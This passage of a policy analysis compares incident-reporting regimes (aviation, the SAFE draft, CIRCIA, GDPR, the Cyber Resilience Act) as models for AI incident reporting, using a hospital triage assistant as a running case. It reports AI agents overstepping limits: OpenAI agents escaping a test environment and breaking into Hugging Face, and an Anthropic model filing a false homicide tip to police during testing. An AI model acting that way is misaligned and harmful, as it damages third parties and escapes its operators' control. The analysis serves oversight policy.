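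Under rules like the EU's, the nurse would have 72 hours to report the patient's injury after learning that the assistant may have contributed. The hospital would then have another 72 hours to tell an authority, for a total of about six days, compared with about six weeks under US device law. The nurse might also have to report a dangerously low rating that someone caught in time. If the laboratory were under official oversight, its engineers would also have to report if they discovered that its model underrated emergencies, even if they had never heard of the hospital.

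Aviation is a better precedent than device law for making AI laboratories report, because engine makers and many parts suppliers hold their own design approvals, and the American reporting duty comes with the approval. But an engine's failure can be judged against an approved specification, and general-purpose models don't have one, which is as much a problem here as in device law.

Aviation law makes the operator preserve flight recorders, which are on board its aircraft. But the triage assistant's logs are probably on the software firm's servers, and some may be at the laboratory, so a duty to preserve them would have to bind whoever holds them.

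### How AI writers use aviation

The most direct borrowing is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for AI security incidents. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published it for comment in August 2026. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft invites both developers and deployers to take part. Members would agree to report when an AI system enters another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Some near misses would count too. Members would have to:

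- notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure, a deadline reported by Cybersecurity Dive;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate;
- provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

In the hospital case, SAFE would not cover the low triage rating, but it might cover the exposed records if the assistant itself had caused the breach.

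SAFE's backers tend to conflate aviation's three arrangements. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a voluntary, confidential system for analysing "flight accidents". But ASRS is mainly for events short of an accident, and accident reports get neither its anonymity nor its waiver of penalties. An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system and compared the software that runs an AI agent to a flight recorder. But ASRS relies on what people write, while flight recorders are used in accident investigations, for which the law requires operators to preserve them. Neither comparison mentions that airlines and designers must report many failures.

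SAFE also lacks two features that made ASRS attractive to pilots. It has no formal safe harbour, meaning a promise of reduced or no penalties for what companies disclose, and no equivalent of NASA, which runs ASRS. Accascina accepts the comparison with aviation but objects that participants would run SAFE themselves, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He wants public-interest institutions to help define incidents and distribute lessons, and he wants lessons to be public by default even though reports stay confidential. Otherwise, a company might keep a lesson secret on safety grounds when it is only embarrassing.

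Membership may be the more immediate problem. Like C3RS, SAFE depends on companies choosing to join, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when the draft appeared, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By contrast, a pilot can report to ASRS even if the airline doesn't want the incident reported.

Other proposals pay more attention to compulsion. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as "security-critical" sectors and argues for a legally mandated regime. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

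- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours for candid, early reports;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

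Kara argues that the rules failed to ensure an independent investigation even after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The package resembles aviation's combination of duties, protection and investigation more closely than SAFE does. But it targets frontier developers, and none of its recommendations gives deployers the duties that operators have in aviation.

A safe harbour may offer companies very little unless they also have enforceable duties whose penalties it can waive. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Flores argues that pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and that controllers can see what aircraft are doing without any report. Pilots who stay silent therefore risk being caught and losing their licences. An AI company that doesn't report an internal test may run little risk of discovery and, if the law prohibited nothing it did, has no penalty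 to avoid.

### Will aviation's arrangements transfer?

Wei and Heim support learning from other industries but raise four doubts about applying aviation's approach to AI: developers compete, the AI industry has almost no unions, AI's harms occur across many sectors, and regulators may come to serve the industry they oversee.

Airlines compete too, so competition alone need not stop AI companies from sharing safety reports. The TWA crash showed the danger of keeping a warning inside one company. An intermediary can help by removing names. But while thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, only a few companies could have trained a particular kind of frontier model, so readers could often guess the source of an anonymous report. The technical details might also reveal trade secrets. Anonymity is therefore likely to work better for staff at the many organisations that use AI than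 for the laboratories.

Unions help negotiate and enforce protection for staff, as in the C3RS agreements. A statute can also provide some of this protection. Regulation 376/2014 forbids employers to retaliate, whether or not their staff belong to a union, and requires each country to designate a body to which staff can complain. The lack of unions is also mainly a problem at AI companies, since many nurses and other workers at deployers already belong to one.

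The objection that AI harms are spread across sectors is harder to answer. No single agency understands triage, lending and software security as well as the FAA understands aircraft. The best answer is to let existing regulators receive reports from the deployers they already oversee, in a common format so that someone can spot a fault in the same model across sectors. This would preserve expertise, but agencies would have to share information promptly, and the EU's restrictions on aviation reports show how confidentiality can hinder that.

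An agency that depends on an industry's goodwill for information risks regulatory capture. Mandatory reports reduce that dependence, and an independent investigator can criticise the regulator as well as the companies, as the NTSB did after the 2025 collision near Washington. NASA's role in ASRS also keeps the system somewhat separate from the FAA, although the FAA pays for it.

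## Cyber incidents and data breaches: duties on the organisation that was hit and on its suppliers

Laws on cyber incidents and data breaches deal mainly with organisations whose systems someone has attacked, whereas device and aviation law deal mainly with products that fail. They divide the duty to report in two further ways. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) makes the victim report to the government, even if the attacker came in through a supplier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the supplier tell the victim, which then tells the authority. A third law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, puts the duty on the manufacturer of the vulnerable product.

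| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIRCIA | Covered entity | Substantial cyber incident | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred |
| CIRCIA | Covered entity | Ransom payment | CISA | 24 hours after paying |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor | Personal data breach | Controller | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 33(1) | Controller | Breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
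| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller | Breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | National response team and the EU agency ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |

### CIRCIA: the victim reports

A covered entity is an organisation in a critical-infrastructure sector that meets criteria CISA will set in a final rule. The U.S. statute requires a covered entity to report ransom payments even when the attack itself is too minor to report. The entity must also preserve relevant data and update its report until it has resolved the incident.

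The statute directs CISA to count unauthorised access as reportable if it was "facilitated through, or caused by" the compromise of a cloud provider, another company that hosts data, or the supply chain. Under CISA's proposed rule of April 2024, this is one of four tests, and meeting any one makes an incident reportable. The others are a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety and resilience, and a significant disruption of operations. A covered entity must therefore report a qualifying incident even if its supplier was at fault.

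The supplier has to report only if it is also a covered entity and the attack meets one of the tests for the supplier's own systems. CIRCIA does not require it to tell its customers. This is a serious gap, because a customer's 72 hours start only when the customer has reason to believe an incident happened, and it may have no reason until the supplier tells it. Lawyers are filling the gap by contract. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) advise companies to require vendors to notify them promptly of anything that might trigger a CIRCIA report.

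A covered entity may have someone else file for it, such as its insurer, law firm, service provider or incident-response company. The legal duty stays with the covered entity, which breaks the law if the service provider forgets to file.

CIRCIA reports have strong legal protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, no federal, state or local government may use information obtained solely from a report to take enforcement action against the organisation that filed it, except where an agency expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and courts may not admit them as evidence. The bar on evidence also covers drafts and other documents that exist only to prepare a report. It does not cover server logs or emails from the incident itself, so an injured patient could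 still demand those in a lawsuit.

If a covered entity fails to report, the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting* lets CISA request information from it and then issue a subpoena. Answers to the first request keep the protections, but answers to a subpoena do not, according to a security executive quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). This gives an organisation a reason to co-operate early, much as a safe harbour would.

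CIRCIA's reporting duties are untested because they begin only with the final rule. CISA missed a statutory deadline for the rule in October 2025 and later targets in May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, and CISA does not appear to have issued the rule by early December. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, so CIRCIA does not yet provide evidence that mandatory reporting works.

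### Objections to CIRCIA's breadth

Poireault reports an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply with the proposed rule. It would cover any organisation in the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to drop the size test.

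They also objected that a covered entity would have to report a qualifying attack on any of its systems, including ones that have nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Fein and colleagues describe warnings that this would flood CISA with reports of little value. Others worried that a database of unfixed weaknesses at thousands of utilities and hospitals would attract attackers. CISA mostly replied by asking critics for specific alternative wording.

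Duplication was the other main complaint. CIRCIA excuses organisations that already send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, but only if that agency has an agreement to share reports with CISA. The proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has since said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), cautions that the final rule's text is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA changed the rule. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), Healey proposes tying each reporting requirement to a public purpose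 before trying to harmonise them.

These objections matter for AI because a rule covering every deployer would be even broader. But they are about loose thresholds, so a lawmaker could meet most of them by exempting small deployers and minor events.

In the hospital case, the proposed rule would cover the hospital if it has at least 100 beds or is a small rural hospital that the government designates as "critical access". If the outsider reached the hospital's own network through the triage assistant, the hospital would have 72 hours to report. If the outsider only copied records stored on the software firm's servers, it is less certain whether the hospital would have to report, because the proposed test refers to the covered entity's own systems and the information in them. The software firm might have to report separately, since the proposal also names manufacturers of moderate- and high-risk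 medical devices. Nobody would have to report the low triage rating, because it resulted from the assistant's mistake rather than an attack.

### GDPR: the supplier tells its customer

GDPR applies to security breaches that expose, alter, destroy or lose personal data. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data for the controller. In a European version of the hospital case, the hospital is the controller and the software firm is its processor. The laboratory is usually another processor, but it becomes a controller if it uses the records for its own purposes, such as training models.

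The controller's 72 hours start when it becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets this in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification* (2023) as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller may first investigate briefly, but it has to do so promptly. If the breach happened at a processor, the controller becomes aware when the processor tells it.

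Suppose the outsider copied the hospital's records from the software firm's server:

1. On the morning of Monday 2 November 2026, the firm notices unusual downloads. By 15:00 it has confirmed that patient records are gone.
2. At 10:00 on Tuesday, the firm tells the hospital. It does not have to assess the risk to patients first, because that is the hospital's job.
3. The hospital now has until about 10:00 on Friday 6 November to tell the data protection authority. If it lacks some details by then, it can send them later.
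4. The hospital must also tell the patients without undue delay, because the theft of health records is likely to put them at high risk.

If the firm had waited until the following Monday to tell the hospital, the hospital's deadline would have moved to Thursday 12 November. The firm would probably have broken Article 33(2), but the hospital would still have been on time. The 72-hour limit therefore does little to control how soon an authority hears of a breach at a supplier. Much depends on the supplier's duty to tell its customer "without undue delay". That phrase sets no fixed number of hours, and many customers write a specific deadline into their contracts.

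American health-privacy law (HIPAA) also requires a supplier that handles patient records to tell the hospital of a breach, and the hospital to tell patients and the government. For large breaches, the law allows up to 60 days for each step.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's reporting rules. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would report through a single online entry point that also serves other EU reporting laws. This proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus that became law in July 2026, and the 72-hour rule stands unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal. Controllers would probably have to report the theft of patient records under both the current and the proposed rules.

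### The Cyber Resilience Act: the manufacturer reports

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected hardware to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, and warn affected users. A hospital or bank that only uses the product has no duty under these provisions. Cyber law is therefore a precedent for duties on developers as well as on deployers, and the choice between them depends on what the authority needs to know. CISA wants to know which critical services are under attack, while the European response teams want to know which product to fix. The manufacturer can usually give them that information for all its customers at once.

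From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including when it is open-source software. A similar rule for AI would require a software firm to tell the laboratory whose model it uses about faults in that model. Neither device law nor the incident provisions of the AI Act require this.

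The Act would probably not apply to the triage assistant, because it exempts products that EU medical device law covers. Even if it did, a low rating would not be reportable, because the Act concerns security.

### Whether breach reporting reduces harm

Every US state has a data breach law, but the states adopted different provisions in different years. Researchers can therefore compare states with and without a given duty, which most other reporting regimes don't allow. Aniket Kesari (2023) did this in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, using consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to measure harm. He compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not, choosing the weights so that complaints in the two had moved together before adoption.

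Requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Laws that only required companies to tell consumers had little effect.

This is better evidence than the counts of reports available for devices and aviation, because it measures an outcome. It suggests that reporting directly to an authority has a benefit beyond that of notice among private parties, perhaps because companies spend more on preventing breaches when they expect a regulator to hear of them. But the study's design cannot establish that mechanism. The study also relies on complaints, which omit thefts that victims never notice or report. And a state that tightened its breach law may have changed other policies around the same time.

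For AI, the finding supports sending incident reports to an authority rather than only along the supply chain. It does not show whether developers or deployers should have the duty to report, because Kesari did not test moving the duty from one firm to another.

### Notice up the chain and down it

Some AI rules share cyber law's deadlines. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the SAFE draft gives its members the same time to tell customers about exposed data. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, recommends drawing on cybersecurity experts because threat intelligence is more mature in their field. That is a reason to copy cybersecurity's methods of sharing information, but it doesn't establish which firm should have to report.

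GDPR's more useful lesson is about who in the supply chain must notify whom. GDPR requires the supplier to tell the customer, whereas Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require the deployer to tell the provider. In both cases, the firm likely to notice the problem first must tell the firm with the main duty to report. A data breach often happens on the supplier's servers, where the supplier sees it first, while the harm from an AI system's bad triage rating appears at the hospital.

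The GDPR and the AI Act differ over when the deadline starts for a firm that learns of an incident from another firm. Under the GDPR, if a hospital's software supplier suffers a breach, the hospital's 72 hours start when the supplier tells it. European regulators suggested in 2017 draft guidance that the controller should count as aware as soon as its processor was, but they dropped the idea. The AI Act is closer to that abandoned approach because the provider's fifteen days can run from the day the deployer learned of the incident. This gives providers a strong reason to make reporting easy for deployers, but it can also put a provider in breach of the Act because a hospital was slow to report.

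Suppliers and the organisations that use their AI systems need to notify each other of incidents. If the laboratory discovers that its model underrates emergencies, the hospital needs to know before it uses the system on another patient. The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to inform deployers when it corrects a system that breaks the rules, but the provider here is the software firm, which may not know what the laboratory discovered.

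Reporting an incident to the AI laboratory is currently voluntary. The EU code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to open clear channels for downstream developers, users and others to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Signatories must also search media reports, research papers and incident databases. A hospital, for example, can use the reporting channels, but the code does not require it to.

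### When the AI system is the source

The main objection to using cyber law as a model is that the law treats the reporter's system as the target of an attack, but in many AI incidents the AI system does the damage and the target belongs to somebody else.

US guidance from October 2026 builds on this difference. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent oversteps its operator's explicit or implicit limits through significant "uninstructed" actions. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so when an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the result is not primarily a control incident. The definition applies during development, testing and use,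 even if the incident affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

A footnote distinguishes control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But a control incident may involve no intrusion, as when an agent moves a machine or makes a payment without permission. The NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly in its press release, as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, which would exclude some internal events that the guidance covers.

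The voluntary guidance includes practices for notifying affected parties and the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but it "may also apply to deployers".

A law that requires only the target of an attack to report it can miss information about the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A duty like CIRCIA's would fall on Hugging Face, if it were a covered entity. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion and the damage, but OpenAI had the agents' instructions and the test records, so it was the company that could explain why the agents had left the test environment.

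California's SB 53, which is aimed at developers, did not require a report either. State officials said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The likely reason is that SB 53 requires a death or injury for a loss of control to be reportable, and nobody was hurt. A break-in at another company is also not in itself deception of the developer. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Otherwise, public information about the incident came from limited, voluntary investigations, which in GovAI's view left important questions unanswered.

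The false tip to Philadelphia's police is even harder for cyber law to cover. One of Anthropic's models submitted the homicide tip during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer recounts. The police website worked as intended and nobody broke into it, so the police had no cyber incident to report. They also had little chance of discovering on their own that the tip came from an AI test.

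A 72-hour reporting deadline like those in CIRCIA and GDPR would barely have helped, because it would have started only when Anthropic discovered what had happened, and most of the delay came before that. A duty to monitor agents and keep logs would be more useful here, because it would help their operator find out sooner.

Both tests suggest that whoever operates the agent should have to report control incidents, because the operator set the limits and can check whether the agent stayed within them. The developer was the operator in both tests. When a bank or hospital runs an agent in its own work, the operator may be the deployer, and a rule that binds only developers would not cover what the agent does there.

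The triage error is neither a cyber incident nor a control incident, but it fits a broader category that NIST proposed in May 2026 for harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. NIST separated this category from attacks on AI systems and attached no reporting duty to it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.
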